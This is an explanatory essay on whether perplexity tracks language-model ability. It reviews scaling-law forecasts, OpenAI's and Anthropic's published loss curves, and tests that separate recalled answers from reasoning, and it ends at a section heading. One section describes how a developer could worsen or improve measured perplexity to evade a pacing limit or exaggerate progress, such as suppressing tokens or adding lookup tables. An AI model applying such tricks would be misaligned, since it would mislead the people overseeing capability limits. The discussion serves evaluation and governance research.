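Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and on tasks. They found that the pretraining data determined this relationship. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and the choice between Llama, which uses attention, and Mamba, which uses a different mechanism, generally had little effect. They conclude that developers should choose data for its effect on tasks and can tune the architecture for efficient training. Because the study measured task performance as loss, it is less direct evidence about how many problems a model solves.

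### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers would like to predict a large model's abilities from cheap experiments on small ones. The first step is to predict the loss, usually with a scaling law of the form

$$L(p, d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and ε is the lowest loss attainable with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers estimate ε and the other constants from trained models. The second step converts the predicted loss L into a task score y, for example with the curve y = ae^{cL} + b, where a, b and c are also estimates.

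The second step often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or suddenly improved after a long period near chance.

Lower loss can still help on the other 61 percent. On tasks where scores improve suddenly, the improvement comes once loss falls far enough, as Du and colleagues found with MMLU. In another set of models, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no apparent trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range. Details of the test also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

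Average scores across tasks are more dependable than scores on individual tasks. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), individual task scores varied considerably between saved copies of a model, especially a small one, and task results were much noisier than loss. Where the task results formed a clear curve, however, the best batch size (the amount of text processed before each update of the weights) was nearly the same for task results as for loss.

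*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports an even closer link. Its models varied in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of data, but their average task results all fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. The paper measures accuracy on tasks such as HellaSwag and reading comprehension. On GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, accuracy was close to chance, so the paper instead measures how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. Loss is also a measure of prediction, so its close link to these results is much weaker evidence that lower loss helps a model solve arithmetic problems.

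Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic recent account in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, so a developer can compare two designs by how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, without forecasting task scores. As a check, they compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where the network rescales its activations. On several easy tests, including elementary science questions, both versions followed the same trend between loss and score.

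This result may not contradict the findings on network shape and mixture-of-experts models, because the experiments covered different conditions. The networks in this comparison had at most 134 million parameters, far too few for a meaningful test on GSM8K, and used all their parameters for every token. Tay and colleagues measured performance after fine-tuning, and Nakamura and colleagues studied reasoning. Equal loss may well imply equal scores on simple tests among similar networks, but not equal reasoning among networks that divide storage and computation differently. According to the 2026 paper, the rule also fails when the training data change.

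Even loss can be hard to forecast. When the team tried only four combinations of training settings for each model size, it found no scaling law. With 256, it found one that accurately predicted the loss of a larger model. But repeated estimates of ε, the floor on loss, varied widely, so forecasts far beyond the tested sizes were unreliable. If two designs perform equally well at small sizes, the choice between them at large sizes may depend on this poorly measured floor.

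### Which comparisons perplexity supports

Perplexity predicts task scores best when the models have the same training data, tokenizer and architecture family, the test text suits the task, and the difference in loss is large. Using bits per character removes the need for a shared tokenizer. Nothing equally simple corrects for different training data, or for architectures that divide storage and computation differently.

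The GSM8K results of Huang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how large a difference in loss is needed to rank models from different developers. On the fitted line, the score rises by about 4.1 points for each 0.01 bits per character that loss falls, and the typical error is 6.8 points. If the errors of two models are independent and normally distributed, one model's loss must be about 0.04 bits per character lower for it to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher. The losses of the seven similar models were all within 0.015 of one another, too close to rank the models reliably.

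Within one model family, smaller differences in perplexity are informative, because the models share most of the other influences on task scores. Du and colleagues found correlations of −0.994 on two tests, which would allow much finer comparisons, at least on those tests and before any post-training. For a harder test, the evaluator also has to know whether the models have passed the threshold at which scores begin to rise, because below it even a large improvement in perplexity may leave the score at chance.

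Ordinary networks therefore also show a gap between perplexity and ability, but added components can make it much wider, as in the earlier comparison of Llama-2 with a datastore and Llama-3 without one. Ordinary networks usually lower their loss by learning many things at once, some of which also help them solve problems. A datastore lowers the loss by supplying likely next tokens, so the trend among ordinary networks can't be used to predict how well a model with a datastore will reason.

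## Can perplexity compare the most capable models?

The leading AI companies usually keep their models' perplexities secret. But on November 22, 2026, OpenAI published figures for its base models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on December 4 with figures going back to Claude 1. Each set comes from a single developer, so small differences within it should mean more than small differences between unrelated models. However, the models people use have since gone through long post-training, and perplexity measured beforehand does not reflect what that training adds.

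### OpenAI's figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the intelligence of AI models comes from one simple process, training a network to compress or predict a very large body of data, and that most AI techniques merely harness that intelligence. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

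机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, summarises his reasons. Perplexity sums up many abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as easily as a benchmark does. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. The average loss on it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, by which point OpenAI's models were producing notable new mathematics. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. If these are nats per token, the perplexities fall from 2.7 to 2.1. That would be far lower than on ordinary prose, probably because syntax and earlier names determine much of what comes next in a program. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still)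 not plateauing*, notes that the chart measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but he finds it fascinating how well it still matches perceived performance.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Perplexities are hard to compare between companies, are not tied to tests that someone could act on, and don't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either.

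Larsen and colleagues think the first problem is fairly easy to fix, because a third party could assemble one test text for all the companies. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, for now, one can compare only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, because each company uses its own data and units.

The second, harder problem is that no one can tell from a loss of 0.76 which tasks a model can do without testing it on them. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

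The size of the progress is hard to judge because the lowest achievable loss on this code is unknown. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 0.172 lower than GPT-4o's 0.904. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.6, the unreleased model closes 57 percent of the gap between GPT-4o and that minimum. If it is 0.2, the model closes 24 percent.

### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. It also reports that scores on a general capability index did not speed up as much.

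Under a scaling law of the kind described in the previous section, the curve should instead flatten as model size and data grow steadily, because each doubling of either reduces loss by less than the last.

One possible explanation for the steep part of the curve is that AI has begun to speed up the research that improves pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. On this account, the steep part of the curve is largely delayed progress. The commenter presents this as the explanation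 that others must improve on, without claiming that it is definitely true.

Anthropic's figures partly support that reading. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, an average fall of 0.020 a year in Anthropic's units. By November 2026 an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of 0.043 a year. Anthropic's loss has therefore also fallen faster in 2026, but only about twice as fast, and that comparison includes an unreleased model of the kind that Cotra and colleagues left out. Much of the sevenfold acceleration may therefore be due to the years when OpenAI's progress stalled. The test text may also have contributed.

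Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the possibility that a chart based on code exaggerates models' general progress. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other writing. Using OpenAI's own code could add to the exaggeration. A company's programs reuse the same function names, comments and conventions, so a model trained on other parts of the codebase would predict the test sample better, even if the sample contained no copied files. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but he considers it possible and notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

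He also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, which changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat part of the curve is hard to interpret. A tokenizer that split the same code into 2.4 percent fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.9 per token to 0.922, enough to cancel out a year of progress at the earlier rate.

### Similar loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

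To show what that leaves out, he set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
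| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

(The two companies' losses are not comparable. Their scores are only roughly so, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by perplexity would put the weaker model first.

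A given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by 0.002, and another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Ordinary post-training can usually turn a base model with a low loss into a fairly capable assistant, but a developer can't tell from the loss how much more capable heavier reinforcement learning could make the same base model.

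The gap exists partly because reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to write out long reasoning before they answer. In a perplexity test, a model can't do this because it has to predict each token of someone else's text immediately. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning than with it.

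Loss and capability look much more closely linked among Anthropic's most recent models. For seven models from 2026 that have both figures, four released and three not, the correlation is −0.95. At least one pair breaks the pattern, as an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4). A larger problem is that Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training over the same months, so loss would correlate with capability even if much of the gain came from post-training.

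### What improves at a fixed perplexity

Open-weight models make it possible to separate the two influences, at least roughly, because anyone can measure the base model. At the end of November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He collected text from after the models' training data ended, measured each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, and fitted the equation

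$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct$$

Here ECI is the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, L is the loss of its base model and t is the finished model's release date. The constant c is how many points scores rise each year among models with the same loss. The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, and c is estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

Over the same period, the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year. Scores at a fixed perplexity therefore rose 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result held for closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, holding perplexity fixed would at most halve the speed of progress.

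Post-training does not necessarily account for all of the 6.9 points, because release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including longer reasoning when answering and perhaps training aimed at the benchmarks. Better pretraining data could also contribute, since Ankner and colleagues found that it can raise task scores without lowering perplexity on the test text.

The estimate may be too low for a longer period because Ivanov included only reasoning models. This excludes the step from ordinary assistants to reasoning models, where OpenAI gained 22 points at nearly constant loss. He also doubts that the trend would hold if developers could no longer improve their base models and put all their effort into later training.

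Ivanov's data also bear on Ord's objection. He measured loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, using a mixture of three datasets for each. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed from one to another. He concludes that the choice of code does not matter much.

That weakens the objection but does not refute it. The single datasets did not always agree as closely as the mixtures did, and OpenAI used a small sample from one codebase. Ivanov also studied how loss relates to capability across open models, whereas Ord questions the shape of one company's curve over time. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same 13 models' losses on recent prose. If the bend in early 2026 were just as sharp on prose, extra training on code could not be the cause.

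### Changing the number without changing the ability

A developer might want to make a model's perplexity look worse than necessary, for instance to stay within a limit. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Yet it could still be extremely capable, because people can say nearly everything without that letter.

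An auditor would notice an infinite perplexity at once, but a finite increase would be less obvious. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and the developer makes the model assign those tokens a much lower probability, which adds 20 nats to the loss on each. The average loss would rise by 0.04, which would lift OpenAI's unreleased model from 0.732 to 0.772 and make it look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

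Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out whatever the developer had suppressed. They also doubt that anyone can define manipulation precisely. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or to filling in gaps, for good technical reasons, and the model's perplexity could get worse as a side effect. The company might also change the tokenizer in some odd way, or train on data that worsen perplexity in a way that is hard to counteract later.

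According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several choices that could worsen a model's measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Developers can change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) towards the end of training, or add other objectives alongside next-token prediction. They can also adopt text diffusion, a method that does not train on the ordinary loss, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Customers do not pay for low loss, so such a change would cost the company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or report a false score.

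A company could even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Perplexity measured at the end of pretraining would then reflect only part of the training it is meant to measure.

Someone who wanted to advertise rapid progress would have the opposite incentive, and could act on it by adding a component that looks up stored text. None of the published analyses reports a developer doing this with a frontier model, so the possibility is inferred from the experiments in earlier sections. Adding ∞-gram counts lowered the loss of Llama-2 70B by 0.16 nats per token on the Pile, while the whole improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's code was 0.141. The texts and tokenizers differ, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale, but a lookup can evidently lower loss by as much as a new generation of models does.

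Retrieval would work well on code. In Norlund and colleagues' replication of RETRO, it helped far more on code than on Wikipedia. A datastore holding the rest of a company's codebase would contain many of the names and stock passages in a held-out sample. The gain would probably be smaller for a frontier model than for Llama-2, because stronger networks benefited less from retrieval. It would also be smaller on new text that shared little with the datastore.

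In tests by Geng and colleagues, mixing datastores into a model's output did not improve its reasoning, so a developer could report a much lower perplexity for a model that was no better at solving problems. Using a lookup does not prove manipulation, however, because the model with Engram's table also did better on benchmarks.

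## Which tests separate a solved problem from a recalled answer?

Since a lookup can lower perplexity without improving reasoning, evaluators also need tests with right answers. But a model can recall those answers from memory too. MMLU and GSM8K have been public for years, so a model may have trained on their questions. The kNN-LM's scores on the two tests could also rise if its datastore contained the answers.

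Researchers have tried to detect recall by changing a test so that a memorized answer is no longer correct. If a model's score falls, the model may have relied on memory, but the new version may also be harder.

### Facts, reasoning and wrong answer keys

Some MMLU questions test only recall. When Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked the Global Facts subject for *Are We Done with MMLU?*, they had to consult outside sources for almost every question. One is about the perceived corruption of Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, which a model can answer only by recall or by guessing. In Formal Logic, a solver can work out many answers from the question itself. The overall score averages both kinds of question, so it can rise because a model has stored more facts.

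Fourteen experts examined 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, and about a third of the 100 had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one Formal Logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

Such errors make differences of two or three points near the top of the scale hard to interpret. They can also expose recall, since a model that reasons correctly should disagree with a wrong answer key, while one that has memorised the key will reproduce it. In Formal Logic and Professional Law, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues see as possible evidence of memorisation. The evidence is weaker in law, where some questions don't say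 that US law applies. A model that assumes it does could still reach the expected answer by reasoning.

The errors affect rankings too. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions but joint first on the sound ones. However, only 43 of the checked questions were sound, and fifth place had just one fewer correct answer than first (39 against 40).

*MMLU-CF* (2024) presents an alternative to MMLU that draws its questions from a broader range of sources. To make recall harder, its developers reworded the questions, shuffled the answer options and replaced some of the options. They also keep the test set secret. GPT-4o scored 73.4 percent on MMLU-CF and 88.0 percent on MMLU. The drop doesn't show how much of the MMLU score came from memory, because the new questions may also be more difficult.

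### Removing the right answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, kept the original questions but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. The wording of the right answer no longer has any connection with the question, so a model can't find it by association. They tested 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. These are some of the scores in English, as percentages:

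| Model | MMLU | Right option replaced | Private exam | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| Llama-2 7B | 40 | 29 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Models lost an average of 57 percent of their original score on MMLU and 50 percent on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the larger loss on the public test as a sign of contamination.

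The change does more than block recall. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9 percent on MMLU, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct in exams. That is a surface statistic, but a model that follows it may still know the subject well.

The altered questions are also harder. A student who can recognise a wrong option 90 percent of the time will reject three in a row only 73 percent of the time, if the judgements are independent. The change also doesn't fully exclude memory, because a model that has memorised the capital of Australia can reject a list of options that omits Canberra.

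The size of the drop is a poor measure of reasoning, and the score on the altered questions is more informative. Llama-2 7B and o3-mini both lost about 27 percent of their MMLU score, but Llama-2 fell close to chance while o3-mini got 65 percent right. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest drop on MMLU, yet o3-mini answered more of the altered questions correctly on both exams. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current ones.

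### New problems of the same kind

A better way to check for memorised answers is to write new problems that match the old ones in difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 problems without AI help, and after several checks the team kept 1,205 as a new set, GSM1k. They matched GSM1k to GSM8K by the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

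They then used people to check how well the two sets matched. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models from 2024 scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly all versions of Mistral and Microsoft's Phi showed a gap. The leading models at the time showed little or no gap. For a model that gets about 80 percent right on each set, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a gap of 8 points is clearly real, while a gap of one or two points could be chance.

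Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Unusually low perplexity on a benchmark's questions can therefore be a sign that a model has memorised some of them.

A small gap does not prove that a model has memorised little. Suppose it recalls the answers to a share m of the public problems and can solve a share s of problems it has never seen. If the recalled problems are no easier or harder than the rest, its scores are

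$$P_{\text{public}} = m + (1-m)\,s, \qquad P_{\text{fresh}} = s$$

and therefore

$$m = \frac{P_{\text{public}} - P_{\text{fresh}}}{1 - P_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A 6-point gap between a model's scores on the public test and on fresh problems implies that it recalls 12 percent of the public answers if it solves half of the fresh problems, and 60 percent if it solves 90 percent of them. A model that solves 95 percent of fresh problems would gain only one point from memorising a fifth of the public test, because it could have solved most of those problems anyway.

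Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models may have seen GSM8K and still be able to solve new problems, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data. The team leans towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. Even models with a large gap could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right.

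Fresh problems can show whether a model depends on having seen particular questions, but not whether it has learned standard solutions to familiar types of problem, since the new problems are of the same types. They stay fresh only while secret, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing theirs by June 2025.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

Instead of writing new problems, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The scores below are percentages:

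| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(Some entries for other models are probably mistakes. For example, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores of 74.6 percent on the new versions, although they scored 61 and 74 percent on the originals.)

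Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average across the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns in their training data and do not reason formally.

In 2025, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the statistical test behind this conclusion treats a model's score on the original problems as exact, although that score comes from only 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the score's standard error is 3.2 points, more than half of the 5.9-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but dispute how much such tests matter to their argument.

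The variation in scores between the 50 sets, which they also found striking, is similar to what chance alone would produce. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores differed by about 15 points. If a model has an 82 percent chance of solving each problem independently, its score on sets of 100 has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best of 50 sets will typically be about 17 points above the worst. The variation shows that the models make mistakes on problems they can sometimes solve, as people do when they make a calculation error.

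The new versions also had somewhat larger numbers and more three-digit answers. The team found that two of the models added and subtracted numbers of that size almost perfectly, so harder arithmetic probably explains little of the drop. It could still contribute, because errors accumulate over several steps.

The effect of irrelevant clauses is much too large to be chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. The researchers suggest that similar wording was common in such models' training data, in problems that did require subtraction.

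Some of the other clauses are less clearly irrelevant. In one problem, the solver must find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader could reasonably think the donation matters, since word problems rarely include irrelevant details. Part of the drop may therefore come from a different reading of the question.

### Changing the rules

A stored answer is even less useful if the rules of the task change. In base 9, for example, 25 + 37 is 63: five and seven make twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this and similar changes on 11 tasks. To make sure that a model had understood the new rules, they also asked it a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are some results for the original GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step, as percentages:

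| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logic, with premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Judging chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

(Guessing would get 50 percent on the chess task.)

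Base 9 sums are a little harder than ordinary ones, partly because the results more often have an extra digit, but difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. GPT-4 scored 60.2 percent in base 8 and 74.0 percent in base 16, both better than in base 9, even though base 16 uses six more digits than base 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so GPT-4's training data probably included more examples in those bases than in base 9.

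The low score in base 9 also understates what GPT-4 could do. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 88.4 percent in base 9 and 99.9 percent in base 8. People would also be slower and less accurate in an unfamiliar base, though Wu and colleagues expect they could get the sums right with enough time.

Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as points on a continuum. Models that did well under the usual rules generally did well under the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Recalling a method is also a normal part of solving a problem. Someone who adds in base 9 remembers how to carry and adapts the procedure. An altered rule tests whether a model can similarly adapt what it has learned.

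### Randomly generated rules

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) uses randomly generated artificial languages to make familiarity even less likely. Each language has three letters and follows the rules of a machine with three internal states. Each letter moves the machine to another state or leaves it where it is, and each state outputs 0 or 1. For example, a machine might output 0 after reading an even number of a's and 1 after an odd number.

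In one task, a model saw 30 letters, each followed by its output except the last, and had to supply the missing output. In the other, it saw 30 valid strings and had to complete a new one. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram predictors that take their counts only from the prompt.

| Method | Missing output (%) | String completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every possible machine | 96.4 | 100.0 |
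| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Best language model on each task | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5, examples only | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5, told how the machine works | 96.7 | 87.5 |

Given only the examples, every language model did worse than the 4-gram. But when the prompt explained the structure, GPT-5 matched the exhaustive search within the margin of error on the first task and came close to the 4-gram on the second. Its main difficulty was therefore discovering the kind of rule, which was much harder than applying it. The GPT-5 figures come from only 30 machines, so they are less certain than those for the smaller models.

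The 4-gram does not understand the machines either, and for some of them no n-gram could solve every case. It still got about 90 percent right by counting short strings in the prompt, so a new problem does not necessarily require reasoning. An evaluator who wants to measure problem solving should therefore check how well a simple counting method does on the same test.

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) stated the rules in full in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. Their 115 tasks, about 85 percent of them newly written, ask models to analyse formal languages or to simulate abstract machines and report details such as the number of steps. OpenAI's o3 did best, getting every part of the answer right on 27.8 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5 did so on 20.0 percent. When each part is marked separately, their scores are 56.3 and 50.9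 percent, so the strict scoring accounts for much of the apparent failure.

The tasks may also contain faults. The example that Dong and colleagues print, a machine for recognising palindromes, has two different instructions for the same state and symbol. The stated rules don't settle which one to follow, so they don't determine the number of steps. If other tasks have the same fault, a model could reason correctly and still get them wrong. The study appeared in April 2026 but tested models from 2025 and earlier.

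### The same question in other words

A model that has solved a problem should give the same answer to any rewording that keeps the meaning. In October 2026, Jiang and Zhai tested this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with questions about people standing in a line. Each prompt lists, in random order, who is directly in front of whom, followed by a question about whether one person is in front of another. In an equivalent prompt, some of the statements are reworded, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and the full list is shuffled again.

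Let R be the share of pairs for which both answers are right, D the share for which both are wrong, and U the share for which only one is right. Then

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{accuracy} = R + \frac{U}{2}, \qquad \text{consistency} = R + D$$

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had an R of 56.8 percent, a D of 10.5 percent and a U of 32.7 percent. Its average accuracy was 73 percent, but its answer depended on the wording for almost a third of the pairs. Consistency alone can also mislead, since a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent and right only half of the time.

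More reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a newer model, GPT-5.4. The first four rows below cover lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts for each length, and the figures are percentages:

| Reasoning effort | Original wording | Equivalent wording | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
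| High, 2,048 people | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

The last row shows that the model could still fail on a longer input without running out of room to reason. Jiang and Zhai also presented the longest problems differently, so length may not be the only cause. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, did sometimes run out of room. It got almost every answer right when it finished reasoning, but counting unfinished answers as wrong cut its accuracy to 87.0 percent on the original wording and 79.1 percent on the equivalent wording.

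High scores on this test are better evidence that a model can apply a simple rule reliably, despite long inputs and changes of wording, than that it can carry out a thousand steps of reasoning. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, so a solver that uses this pattern can answer from a single sentence about either of them.

Newer OpenAI models have produced notable new mathematics. A model can't have recalled a result that nobody had found before, although it may have recalled the methods it used.

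Jiang and Zhai also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on similar problems that did not use "in front of" or "behind". After supervised training on examples with answers, the model scored 100 percent on the relations it had practised, but its accuracy with "in front of" hardly changed, from 55.6 to about 56 percent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and consistent answers, raised accuracy with "in front of" to 81.2 percent. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better in general. But if the test had covered only the practised relations, the supervised model would have scored perfectly, and its failure to apply the same rule in other words would have gone unnoticed.

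## How should a change that lowers perplexity be evaluated?

When a change lowers a model's perplexity, an evaluator can look for the cause in three ways: tracing the model's answers to stored text, checking which words it now predicts better, and removing the stored text or the weights that hold it. Researchers have tried all three on ordinary models. Each has weaknesses, so an evaluator also needs to test problem solving directly.

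### Tracing answers to stored text

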